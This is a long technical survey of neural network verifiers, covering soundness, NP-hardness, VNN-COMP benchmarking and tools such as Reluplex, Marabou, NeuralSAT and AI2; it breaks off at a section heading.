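# The university groups behind neural network verifiers: their tools, methods and people

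## What a neural network verifier does and how verifiers are compared

A neural network verifier is a program that tries either to prove that a neural network behaves as its user specified for every input in a given set, or to find an input for which it does not. Testing cannot provide such a proof, because the inputs are usually real numbers and even a small region contains infinitely many of them. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the early methods, starts by noting that a network can do well on a large sample and still be open to adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate changes to an input that alter the output.

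Verifiers have improved a lot in a short time. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented one of the first practical verifiers in *Reluplex*. It proved properties of networks with 300 neurons, while earlier dedicated tools had managed networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the 2026 round of the field's yearly competition, which included an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Network size alone slightly overstates what the tools can do, since some of the problems set for that classifier allow only a single pixel to change.

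### Networks, queries and answers

A feedforward network computes its output layer by layer. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies an activation function. Most verification work concerns the ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function max(0, x). A ReLU with a positive input is active and returns that input, while one with a negative input is inactive and returns 0. Everything else in such a network is linear, so if every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, the whole network becomes one linear function. Standard software can quickly find that function's largest value over a simple region by linear programming.

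A verification query consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs and a condition on the outputs. Tools negate the query, so they look for an allowed input whose output breaks the condition. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) explains that the field took this convention from logic solvers. SAT, short for satisfiable, means that an input breaking the condition exists and the property is false. UNSAT means that none exists and the property holds. Newcomers often confuse the two because the negative-sounding term is the one that confirms the property.

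Researchers most often check local robustness, which means that no change to an input within a stated size alters the network's classification. For an image x with correct class t, the verifier must show that the score for t stays above every other score on all images x′ whose pixels each differ from x by at most ε. In one competition benchmark ε is 1/255, one brightness step on the usual 256-level scale. A proof covers only the neighbourhood of one image, so checking a hundred images takes a hundred queries.

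Other properties describe how a controller should act. A prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, uses 45 small networks that map sensor data about two aircraft to one of five pieces of advice. Katz and colleagues proved, among other properties, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. The allowed inputs for this property are a large region of flight situations that isn't centred on a single example.

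### A worked example

A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is enough to show how the main methods differ. Let both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and let

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2).

Let a = x1 + x2 and b = x1 − x2. The property to prove is y ≤ 2.5. It is true because the largest value of y is 2, reached for example at x1 = 1, x2 = 0.

The method that needs the least computation treats every quantity as an interval. Both a and b lie in [−2, 2], so each ReLU returns a value between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property. They are loose because a reaches 2 only when x2 = 1 and b reaches 2 only when x2 = −1, but the calculation ignores that both depend on the same x2.

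A better method keeps that dependence by replacing each ReLU with straight lines. Over the range from −2 to 2, the graph of ReLU(a) never rises above the line from (−2, 0) to (2, 2), which gives ReLU(a) ≤ a/2 + 1. Together with the facts that ReLU(a) ≥ 0 and ReLU(a) ≥ a, this line encloses the graph in a triangle, hence the name triangle relaxation. (For a general range from l to u with l < 0 < u, the upper line is u(a − l)/(u − l).) Adding the two upper lines gives

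y ≤ a/2 + 1 + b/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The x2 terms cancel and the bound drops from 4 to 3, which is still above 2.5. The remaining error is visible at x1 = 1, x2 = 0, where a and b both equal 1. Each ReLU returns 1 at that point, but the relaxation allows 1.5 for each.

To close the gap, a verifier splits the problem into cases. If a case fixes the sign of a, ReLU(a) is exactly 0 or exactly a, so the triangle's slack disappears.

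| Case | Upper bound on y | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| a ≤ 0 | b/2 + 1 | 2 |
| a ≥ 0, sign of b open | a + b/2 + 1 | 3 |
| a ≥ 0 and b ≤ 0 | a = x1 + x2 | 2 |
| a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0 | a + b = 2·x1 | 2 |

The case a ≤ 0 needs no further split. The case a ≥ 0 still gives a bound of 3, at x1 = x2 = 1, so the verifier splits it again on the sign of b, and both halves then give a bound of 2. The tree's three leaves together cover every allowed input, and each has a bound below 2.5, which proves the property.

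The work a query takes depends on how close its threshold is to the true maximum of y. Interval bounds alone would prove y ≤ 4.5, and the triangle relaxation would prove y ≤ 3.5 without any splitting. Evaluating the network at (1, 0) is enough to disprove y ≤ 1.5.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. Interval bounds and the triangle are both sound, because their errors can only raise the upper bound. A verifier is complete if it always reaches a definite answer given enough time. Neither bounding method is complete on its own, since each would return "unknown" for y ≤ 2.5. Case splitting makes them complete for ReLU networks, because a tool can keep splitting until every ReLU has a fixed state and what remains is linear.

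Attack methods instead search for a violating input by trial or by following gradients. A successful attack settles a query as SAT, but a failed one doesn't prove that the property holds. Most tools still run an attack first because it takes little compute and often finds a violation when the property is false.

Authors define "complete" differently, so completeness claims from different papers may not be comparable. Liu and colleagues require that a complete solver never return "unknown" and that every violation it reports be real. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier complete if it returns "true" for every true property. By that definition, an attack that outputs "true" whenever it finds no violation is complete, although it is unsound.

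The same paper raises a harder problem about soundness. Verifiers prove statements about a network computed with exact real numbers, but deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic, where rounding makes results depend on the order of operations. In 64-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 2^53 and then subtracting 2^53 can give 0, while subtracting first gives 1. Szász and colleagues built networks that use such differences to detect the environment they run in and change their behaviour, and every verifier they tested missed the change. These networks had a deliberate backdoor, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often networks without one violate the properties proved about them. Still, in nearly all of this literature, "sound" is a claim about the mathematical model of the network.

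### Why the problem is hard

Two ReLUs have four combinations of active and inactive, and n ReLUs have up to 2^n. For an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 ReLUs, that is about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues noted that general-purpose solvers ended up enumerating cases this way, and so could handle only very small networks. But 2^n is an upper bound. The worked example needed three cases instead of four, and bounds often show that a ReLU's input stays on one side of zero throughout the region, so that ReLU needs no split.

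Even a cleverer method probably cannot avoid the explosion on every query, because the problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly using a short certificate, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. Unless P equals NP, which almost nobody expects, no algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with the instance's size.

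Katz and colleagues argued for this by translating a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a verification query. A 3-SAT problem has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each of which demands that at least one of three variables or negated variables be true. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. For a clause with entries q1, q2 and q3, the expression

1 − max(0, 1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

equals 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 if none is. One ReLU computes it, and 1 − x handles a negated variable. A final neuron adds up the clauses, and the sum reaches the number of clauses exactly when all of them hold. A verifier that could decide whether the sum ever gets that high would solve the 3-SAT problem.

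The difficulty is that a network's inputs are not restricted to 0 and 1. The original proof tried to force each input x close to one of those values by computing max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) and requiring the result to lie between 0 and ε. But x = 0.5 also meets this requirement, because both terms are 0. If every input is 0.5, every clause adds up to 1.5, so every formula looks satisfiable. Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired this step in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, along with the argument that the problem belongs to NP. For that argument, Katz and colleagues had proposed the violating input as the certificate, without showing that it has few enough digits to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead used the list of active and inactive ReLUs. Given that list, linear programming checks the rest.

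The theorem therefore stands, and it is hard to avoid by simplifying the network. Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem remains NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output. They avoided NP-hardness by capping the number of ReLUs, which puts a fixed limit on the number of cases. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves hardness for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and at most four neurons per layer, as long as the networks can be deep. A query with few inputs can therefore still be hard, even though tools often do well on such queries by cutting the input region into pieces.

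Assuming randomised algorithms cannot solve all NP problems quickly, *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that no sound and complete verifier can be fast on average for every starting network, even after Gaussian noise of size 2^−11 is added to every weight. Hard queries therefore do not all depend on exact weight values. The result concerns networks chosen by an adversary. Trained networks may usually be easier, and the everyday success of the tools suggests that many are.

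The two answers also differ in how easily they can be checked. A SAT answer comes with the violating input, which anyone can run through the network. Proving that a property holds for all inputs is coNP-complete, as *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) explains, and no short certificate is known for such problems in general. The competition's rules reflect this difference.

### Where the tools came from

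Researchers from several older fields approached this problem with the methods they already had. At Stanford, the work was done by people who built SMT solvers, programs that decide logical formulas containing arithmetic. Others wrote the network as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and solved it with commercial software. Specialists in program analysis used abstract interpretation, which runs a program on shapes that enclose whole sets of values. Control engineers used reachability analysis, which computes every state a physical system can reach, and the Oxford researchers had a background in model checking, the exhaustive examination of a system's possible states. Machine-learning researchers wanted bounds they could compute quickly enough to use during training. The methods have since become more alike. *Lookahead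 Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) observes that the leading complete tools, whether they developed from SMT solvers or from bound propagation on graphics processors, are all forms of branch-and-bound, the systematic version of the case tree above. The groups' backgrounds still show in some tools. In 2026, George Mason's NeuralSAT still used clause learning from logic solvers, and Munich's CORA still analysed controllers together with the systems they control.

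### How VNN-COMP compares tools

According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), each verifier had its own format for networks and properties before 2020, so a fair comparison was laborious. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, grew out of a 2019 workshop and has run every year since 2020. The first round was friendly and had no winner. The eight teams ran their tools on their own machines, with 4 to 40 processors and 16 to 756 GB of memory. Brix and colleagues concede that the results were not comparable.

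Common formats came into use in 2021. The network is stored in ONNX, a general exchange format for neural networks, and the property is written in VNN-LIB, a small language modelled on the one that SMT solvers share. For the example network, the property file would confine each input to the range from −1 to 1 and assert the violation, that the output exceeds 2.5, in keeping with the SAT and UNSAT convention.

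Version 1.0 of the VNN-LIB format had three faults that took years to fix, in version 2.0. According to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), it had no formal syntax, so tools accepted mutually incompatible variants. It also could not describe a query about two networks at once or state whether numbers were real or floating-point. In the 2026 competition, every benchmark in the main track came in both the old and new formats. A few other benchmarks came only in the new one, including queries that compare two ACAS Xu networks.

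The organisers now run all the tools themselves, on rented Amazon machines of roughly equal price. Equal price is a sensible compromise, since identical hardware would favour the tools it suited. In 2026 a team could choose, for example, 64 virtual processors and no graphics processor, or 32 virtual processors and a graphics processor with 24 GB of memory. Ten of the 13 tools ran on a machine with a graphics processor that year.

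Each query is scored separately. A correct answer, whether a proof or a violating input, earns 10 points. A wrong answer loses 150 points, up from 100 in the early rounds, and a timeout or an "unknown" scores nothing. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 150/160, about 94%. Early rounds also gave a bonus for speed. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that this bonus was dropped that year. Speed still matters because queries have time limits, such as 116 seconds for each of the 186 ACAS Xu queries.

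The organisers then scale the scores on each benchmark, a set of related queries, so that the best tool gets 100, and add up each tool's scaled scores. This gives every benchmark equal weight, however many queries it has. In 2026 one benchmark of sentence classifiers had 1,080 queries and one of safety certificates for controllers had 12. If the best tool solves everything, a query in the smaller benchmark is worth 90 times as much as one in the larger. The total also favours tools that can read many kinds of network, as Brix and colleagues acknowledge, because a tool scores zero on any benchmark whose networks it cannot read. A specialised verifier can therefore be the best on its own kind of network and still finish near the bottom.

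Since 2024 the competition has had two tracks. A benchmark goes into the regular track if at least half of the participating teams vote for it, and into the extended track if it gets fewer votes but at least one. In 2026 the regular track had 24 benchmarks and the extended track had six.

Nobody knows the right answer to most of the queries in advance, so the organisers need a rule for disagreements. In 2021 they took a majority vote among the tools. Since 2022 a tool that returns SAT has had to supply a violating input, which the organisers run through the network to check that it breaks the property. Rounding complicates this check. Earlier rounds accepted inputs that missed the constraints by a tiny margin, which can make a true property appear false. In the example network, y ≤ 2 is true for all allowed inputs, but x1 = 1.00005, just outside the allowed range, gives y = 2.0001. From 2026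 the input must satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output condition holds only to within 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the organisers do not count the result as evidence against another tool's UNSAT.

A wrong UNSAT is much harder to catch, because it comes to light only if another tool finds a violation. Two benchmarks are designed to expose such errors. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built SAT ReLU by encoding 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, as networks. The encoding uses the same kind of construction that Katz and colleagues used in their hardness proof, so the right answers are known beforehand. The team behind alpha-beta-CROWN, the tool that won the competition that year, built SoundnessBench, which hides violating inputs where standard attacks are unlikely to find them.

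That team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026. From some of them, it removed the queries that its own older method, CROWN, could already prove. This makes the benchmarks harder for every tool, but also tailors them to the limits of one method. Teams may also tune their tools separately for each benchmark. Brix and colleagues warn that the successful tools have many modes and settings, and that a user without inside knowledge may struggle to choose among them for a new problem. A VNN-COMP score is therefore best read as a measure of how a verifier performs when its own developers configure it.

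## Stanford, the Hebrew University and George Mason: verifiers built as logic solvers

Reluplex came out of Stanford, where Clark Barrett and David Dill built SMT solvers, and Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer worked on aircraft collision avoidance and supplied the networks to verify. Guy Katz, the first author, later continued the work at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and the two universities have developed its successor, Marabou, together. A separate group at George Mason University also started from SMT solving and built a competing tool, NeuralSAT.

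### Simplex with ReLUs

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver combines a SAT engine with a theory solver. The SAT engine assigns true or false to the statements in a formula, and the theory solver checks whether the arithmetic statements assigned true can all hold at once. If they can't, the SAT engine backtracks and tries another assignment. For linear arithmetic, the theory solver usually runs the simplex method, a standard linear programming algorithm.

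Simplex looks for values that satisfy a set of linear equations and keep every variable between a lower and an upper bound. It starts with all variables at 0, which satisfies the equations but may break some bounds, and then repairs one broken bound at a time. Each repair also moves other variables to keep the equations true, which can break other bounds. If a variable is out of bounds and none of the variables it depends on has room to bring it back, the constraints have no solution.

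ReLUs don't fit this scheme because they aren't linear. General-purpose solvers failed because they wrote each ReLU as an either-or statement and left the SAT engine to work through the combinations. Katz and colleagues built the ReLU into the theory solver instead. They gave each neuron two variables, b for the value entering the ReLU and f for the value leaving it. Simplex already lets variables violate their bounds during the search. Reluplex also lets f differ from max(0, b), and repairs these mismatches later.

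Their own example is a network with one input x that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals x as long as x isn't negative. The query asks whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at 0, and the search runs as follows:

1. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5. The output must equal f1 + f2, so f1 rises to 0.5 too.
2. Now f1 is 0.5 while b1 is still 0. Reluplex repairs the pair by raising b1 to 0.5.
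3. Since b1 must equal x, x rises to 0.5.
4. Since b2 must equal −x, b2 falls to −0.5. The second pair needs no repair, because f2 = 0 is the right output for a negative b2.

Every constraint now holds, so the answer is SAT with x = 0.5. The search never had to guess which ReLUs were active.

On harder queries the repairs may never end. Reluplex therefore counts them and splits on a ReLU after repairing its pair five times, a threshold that Katz and colleagues found by experiment. One branch then requires b ≥ 0 and the other b ≤ 0. The equations yield tighter bounds during the search, which can determine which case applies to a ReLU without a split. In the team's tests, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often determined the case for all the others. Reluplex also traces each contradiction to the split that caused it. If the search is eight splits deep and the fifth split caused the contradiction,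 it undoes splits six to eight at once.

SMT solvers normally compute with exact fractions, but Reluplex used floating-point numbers because exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower and a large query can need millions of simplex steps. Reluplex measured the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations when the error passed 10^−6. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this raised confidence in the answers but did not guarantee soundness.

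### The aircraft collision-avoidance test

The ACAS Xu system originally stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, and engineers worried about fitting it into certified aircraft hardware. The 45 networks that could replace the table use less than 3 MB. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. It takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It has 300 ReLUs in six layers.

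Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with existing solvers on eight easy queries, which asked whether a particular output could reach a given value. They used two of the networks and a four-hour limit. Reluplex solved all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three in about a second each and timed out whenever a query needed case splits. The SMT solvers Yices and MathSat solved two each, while CVC4 and Z3 solved none. All eight queries had a solution, so the comparison tested how well the tools found inputs and gives little evidence of how well they proved properties.

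The ten harder properties did require proofs:

| Property | Networks tested | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timeouts | 110 hours |
| 2 | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
| 3 | 42 | all proved | 7.8 hours |
| 4 | 42 | all proved | 3.5 hours |
| 5 | 1 | proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6 | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
| 7 | 1 | timeout | – |
| 8 | 1 | violated | 11 hours |
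| 9 | 1 | proved | 28 hours |
| 10 | 1 | proved | 5.5 hours |

Reluplex settled 166 of 171 queries. Property 1 concerns the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The proofs of Property 1 took 1.5 million case splits across 41 networks, a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

Thirty-five networks violated property 2, which requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advice for a distant, slow aircraft. Katz and colleagues judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The violation of property 8, however, revealed a real mismatch between a network and the lookup table. Simulations had already shown signs of it, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

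The time also depended heavily on the size of the input region. For one point on one network, Reluplex proved robustness to changes of 0.01 in 6 seconds and to changes of 0.1 in four hours. Later tools were much faster. By 2023 NeuralSAT could solve 184 of the competition's 186 ACAS Xu queries within 15 minutes each.

### Marabou

In 2019 the group replaced Reluplex with Marabou, a new implementation of the same procedure with its own simplex engine. Marabou handled ReLU and maximum functions but could do little reasoning about the network as a whole. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes how much the tool has changed since then.

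The largest change is that DeepSoI has replaced Reluplex as the default search. The name comes from "sum of infeasibilities", an optimisation method that adds up how far an assignment violates each constraint and then tries to bring the total to zero. DeepSoI applies this method to the ReLUs, starting from a relaxed version of the problem. For a ReLU with input b and output f, the violation can be measured as f − max(0, b).

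For the example network and the query y ≥ 2.5, the triangle relaxation allows x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 with both ReLU outputs at 1.25. The correct outputs are 1 and 1, so the total violation is 0.5. This is the smallest possible violation, because the two outputs must add up to at least 2.5 and the real network never exceeds 2. But DeepSoI searches partly at random, so stopping at 0.5 doesn't prove that 0 is impossible. Marabou then splits on the ReLU with the largest estimated effect on the total and repeats the search in each branch.

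Marabou 2.0 also recomputes bounds on all the neurons every time the search reaches a new state, so a split that fixes one ReLU can tighten the bounds on many later ones and avoid further splits. By default it uses linear bounds called DeepPoly or CROWN, which other groups developed. Marabou now expresses a split as a change of bounds instead of adding equations, which cut the running time of its simplex engine by more than half. Users with a Gurobi licence can also hand the whole problem to Gurobi after the first rounds of bounding, because each solver does well on queries that are hard for the other.

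Wu and colleagues compared version 2.0 with an early version on 745 queries, giving each version one processor core and an hour per query. The new version was at least 2 times faster on 428 queries and at least 10 times faster on 263. Median peak memory fell from 604 MB to 57 MB. The queries came from applications that both versions could handle, so the comparison doesn't cover features found only in the new version.

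Marabou's Python interface lets a user load one or several networks and add any linear constraint between their variables, including hidden neurons. Guy Amir and colleagues used this to look for infinite loops in a robot's navigation system. They joined k copies of the control network, so that each copy's action determined the next copy's input, and required the last state to equal the first. Marabou found loops where gradient-based search had found none, and the researchers saw such loops in the real robot.

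Researchers also used Marabou to check Decima, a network that schedules jobs on computing clusters, for whether users could get their jobs scheduled earlier by misreporting what they need. Marabou proved that they couldn't for most of the job profiles tested, and found some for which they could. Others have used it to find sets of input features that are enough to fix a network's decision, to remove neurons without changing the output beyond a set margin, and to make the smallest change to a network's weights that corrects a given error. These uses rely on Marabou accepting whatever constraints the user writes, as SMT solvers do. A tool designed only for local robustness would need new code for most of them.

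### Proof certificates

SAT and SMT solvers commonly back an UNSAT answer with a proof that a separate program can check. Isac, Barrett and colleagues brought this practice to neural network verifiers by adding it to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022).

They relied on the Farkas lemma, a classical result about linear constraints. If a set of linear equations has no solution within the given bounds, then some weighted sum of the equations makes this obvious. Consider the branch of the example query y ≥ 2.5 in which a and b are both active. The equations are

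y = f_a + f_b, f_a = a, f_b = b, a = x1 + x2, b = x1 − x2.

Adding all five with weight 1 gives y = 2·x1. This is a contradiction, because y is at least 2.5 and 2·x1 is at most 2. The certificate for this branch is just the weights (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), and a checker only has to redo the sum.

A complete proof is a tree that follows the case splits, with a list of weights at each leaf. Some steps need lemmas, because the Farkas lemma covers only linear reasoning. For instance, the branch where a is inactive uses the fact that f_b is at most 2, which follows from b ≤ 2 and the definition of the ReLU. The proof records each such fact with the rule that produced it. To keep the records short, Marabou stores one list of weights for each variable's current lower bound and one for its current upper bound, and updates them whenever a bound improves.

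Isac and colleagues tested Marabou's proof production on 180 ACAS Xu queries. Marabou answered UNSAT on 113 of them and produced a certificate for each. The checker rejected 77 of the certificates' 1.46 million leaves, and accepted every leaf for 97 of the 113 queries. The SMT solver cvc5, which computes exactly, then proved all 77 rejected leaves in under 20 seconds each, so Marabou's answers were right even where its certificates were faulty. Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, but that figure understates the slowdown because the experiment switched off the bounding methods that couldn't yet produce proofs. The proofs also relied on Marabou's initial simplification of each query being correct.

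Because a checker can have bugs too, Remi Desmartin and colleagues wrote one in Imandra, a theorem prover, and formally proved it correct. Their checker lacks some basic optimisations, which restricts it to small networks.

Proof size was another obstacle because Marabou recorded many lemmas that the final argument never used. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, worked backwards from each contradiction and kept only the lemmas it depended on. They then looked for lemmas that contributed too little to be needed. In the branch above, the two sides differ by 0.5, so a proof could do without any lemma that improved the sum by less than that. Their best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but increased solving time by 7% to 20%. On ACAS Xu, the older version had run out of memory on 57 of 180 queries.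 Removing the unused lemmas eliminated these failures and raised the number of UNSAT answers from 82 to 107.

### Learning from conflicts

Analyzing proofs turned out to be useful in the search itself. Much of the speed of SAT solvers comes from clause learning. When a combination of choices fails, the solver works out which of them caused the failure and records a rule, called a clause, that excludes that combination from the rest of the search.

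Suppose the example network had a third ReLU, c, with no influence on y, and the solver split on c first. With c active, it would find that a cannot be inactive when y ≥ 2.5. This refutation doesn't depend on the state of c, so the solver can record that a must be active and skip the case where a is inactive when it later examines the branch with c inactive. A search that recorded only the whole path, "c active and a inactive", would have to refute that case again.

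*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) reads these causes directly from the Farkas certificates. The tool joins Marabou to CaDiCaL, a leading SAT solver, and keeps in each learned clause only the splits that the certificate used. It also writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT proofs, so the existing checker Carcara can read them.

PICID allows a fairly clean test of clause learning, because the same solver can run with and without it. On 180 ACAS Xu queries, single-threaded PICID proved 95 properties, while Marabou, writing the same kind of proof, proved 82. On 540 queries about handwritten digits, PICID proved 209 and Marabou proved 165. PICID found fewer violations on the digits, 25 to Marabou's 36, so clause learning mainly helped with proofs.

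The certificates also revealed an error on one query about a controller's safety certificate, where PICID answered UNSAT although a violation existed. PICID's proof had gaps marking the cases it had failed to establish, and the error had to be in one of those cases.

Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, extended the idea from one query to a series. Many tasks, such as finding the largest change to an image that leaves its classification intact, require a run of nearly identical queries. Verifiers usually start from scratch each time, but a combination of ReLU states that is impossible for one query is also impossible for any stricter one. In the example network, "a and b both active" is impossible for y ≥ 2.5, and so also for y ≥ 2.8. The combination is possible for y ≥ 1.5, as the input (1, 0) shows, so the conflict can't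 be reused for that query.

The gain depended on how often one query was a stricter version of another. Elsaleh and colleagues saw the largest gain when they repeatedly cut the input region into smaller pieces, because every piece is a stricter version of the region it came from. Across 491 such queries, the average time fell from 84 to 44 seconds, a speed-up of 1.9 times. When they searched for the largest safe change to an image, a query could reuse only conflicts from larger changes, and the speed-up was 1.35 times. When they explained decisions about traffic signs, only 70 of 1,000 images produced any conflicts to reuse. Even for those images, the final explanations were barely smaller, averaging 844 input features instead of 849.

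### NeuralSAT and the claim that it scales better

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, had already built clause learning into NeuralSAT. They argued that Reluplex and Marabou had borrowed the structure of SMT solvers while giving up some of the techniques that make those solvers fast. (DPLL(T) is the name of the standard design that couples a SAT engine to a theory solver.)

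NeuralSAT gives each ReLU a true-or-false variable for active or inactive. It picks a value for one variable, computes bounds on the output, and checks whether a violation is still possible. If no violation is possible, it learns a clause and backtracks. Otherwise, it looks for other ReLUs whose state the new bounds have fixed, and continues. It computes the bounds with LiRPA, an existing library that runs on graphics processors (GPUs) for large networks. After 300 branches or 50 seconds, NeuralSAT restarts, dropping its current choices but keeping the learned clauses, so that it can try a different order.

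Duong and colleagues claim that clause learning lets NeuralSAT scale beyond Marabou, but they found little difference on small networks. NeuralSAT and the 2021 version of Marabou each solved 184 ACAS Xu queries, and NeuralSAT solved 57 queries to Marabou's 55 on digit classifiers with up to about 1,500 neurons. Marabou still scored slightly higher on both, because the scoring rules of the time gave ten points for a proof and, as Duong and colleagues applied them, one for finding a violation.

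Marabou returned errors on the larger networks, which had up to 62,000 neurons, so it could not be compared directly with NeuralSAT on them. NeuralSAT solved 187 of 203 queries on one set of these networks, but clause learning may not be the reason it could handle them. MN-BaB, a verifier from ETH Zurich that also uses GPUs but has no clause learning, solved 181 of the same queries and proved one more property than NeuralSAT. Fast bounds seem to account for most of the gap between NeuralSAT and Marabou.

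Duong and colleagues also point to the size of the learned clauses. In their largest network, a clause contained 16 neurons on average and so excluded 2^62448 combinations. Any branch-and-bound tool excludes just as many when it closes a branch after 16 splits. A clause helps only if it rules out combinations that the search would otherwise have to visit again.

Duong and colleagues' better evidence comes from 60 deliberately hard queries, of which NeuralSAT solved 58 with restarts and 38 without. Both versions learned clauses, so the test measures only what restarts add to clause learning. MN-BaB solved 47 of these queries and alpha-beta-CROWN solved all 60. The selection put those two tools at some disadvantage because it excluded queries that they solved within 20 seconds.

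### Proofs against speed

The PICID experiments also show what detailed proofs cost. Isac and colleagues ran the tools on ACAS Xu without GPUs, with a limit of 90 minutes per query:

| Tool | Queries answered, of 180 | UNSAT answers | Proofs that passed the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, writing Alethe proofs | 122 | 82 | 82 |
| PICID, 16 cores | 155 | 110 | 98 |
| NeuralSAT | 180 | 135 | 58 |

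NeuralSAT answered every query, and its advantage here did not come from GPUs. But it produced no proof for 55 of its UNSAT answers, and for another 22 the check ran out of time or memory. Its proofs are compact because they leave much of the reasoning to the checker, which repeatedly calls an MILP solver. That solver uses floating-point arithmetic, so the check can suffer the same rounding errors as the verifier. Carcara uses exact arithmetic and checks smaller steps.

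PICID gives up the fast layer-by-layer bounds to produce detailed proofs, because nobody has yet worked out how to turn those bounds into such proofs efficiently. The largest networks in its tests had 1,024 neurons.

GPUs also compute those bounds quickly, because the work is largely matrix multiplication. Each step of simplex depends on the one before, so a solver built around it gains less from a GPU. In 2024 Wu and colleagues still listed GPU support for Marabou as future work, along with clause learning, which SAT solvers had used for decades. NeuralSAT had both a year earlier, but its developers computed the bounds on GPUs with a library that the alpha-beta-CROWN researchers had written.

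## ETH Zurich: verifiers built on program analysis

Martin Vechev, Markus Püschel and their doctoral student Gagandeep Singh analysed ordinary programs at ETH Zurich before they turned to neural networks. Their library ELINA speeds up numerical domains, the families of shapes used to describe the possible values of a program's variables. Polyhedra are the most precise of the common shapes, but a polyhedron over many variables can need exponentially many constraints. ELINA reduces the computation by dividing the variables into groups that don't constrain one another and storing a smaller polyhedron for each group. The verifiers DeepZ and DeepPoly use ELINA.

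### Running a network on shapes

Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, runs a program on a shape that encloses all its possible inputs. Each operation needs a transformer, a rule that takes the shape before the operation and returns one that contains everything the operation can produce. If the final shape lies inside the set of permitted outputs, the property holds for every input. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the part of the shape outside that set may contain only points that the program never reaches.

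*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the choice of shape with the four points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The smallest box around them contains nine points with whole-number coordinates, while the paper's zonotope contains seven and its polyhedron five. A zonotope is the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding a list of fixed directions, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. Two variables can share such a number, so a zonotope can represent their dependence on the same input, which a box cannot.

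A feedforward network is a program without loops, which cause much of the difficulty in ordinary program analysis, but it can have tens of thousands of variables. AI2, the group's first verifier, could use any of the three shapes, but with polyhedra it took several days on even the smallest test networks.

Zonotopes pass through linear layers without losing precision. For a ReLU, AI2 used general-purpose operations from program analysis. It cut the zonotope where the neuron's input is zero, set the neuron to 0 in the negative part, and enclosed both parts in a new zonotope. Cutting and rejoining both add points that the network never reaches. AI2 could also keep up to a fixed number of separate zonotopes, a limited form of case splitting.

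Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 on brightening attacks, where each bright pixel may independently become brighter. Ten images and six attack strengths gave 60 properties per network. On a digit classifier with nine layers of 200 neurons, AI2 proved 11 properties with boxes, 43 with single zonotopes and 45 with sets of up to 64 zonotopes. With single zonotopes, it took less than 10 seconds per property on average. Reluplex, given an hour per property, proved none of the 60, although it found violations for some, which AI2 cannot do. In one example image the strongest attack could change 84 of the 784 pixels, so these results are weak evidence of how AI2 would perform on the harder task of letting every pixel vary. AI2 also analysed convolutional networks, which Reluplex did not support, with 53,000 neurons.

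### A zonotope rule for ReLU

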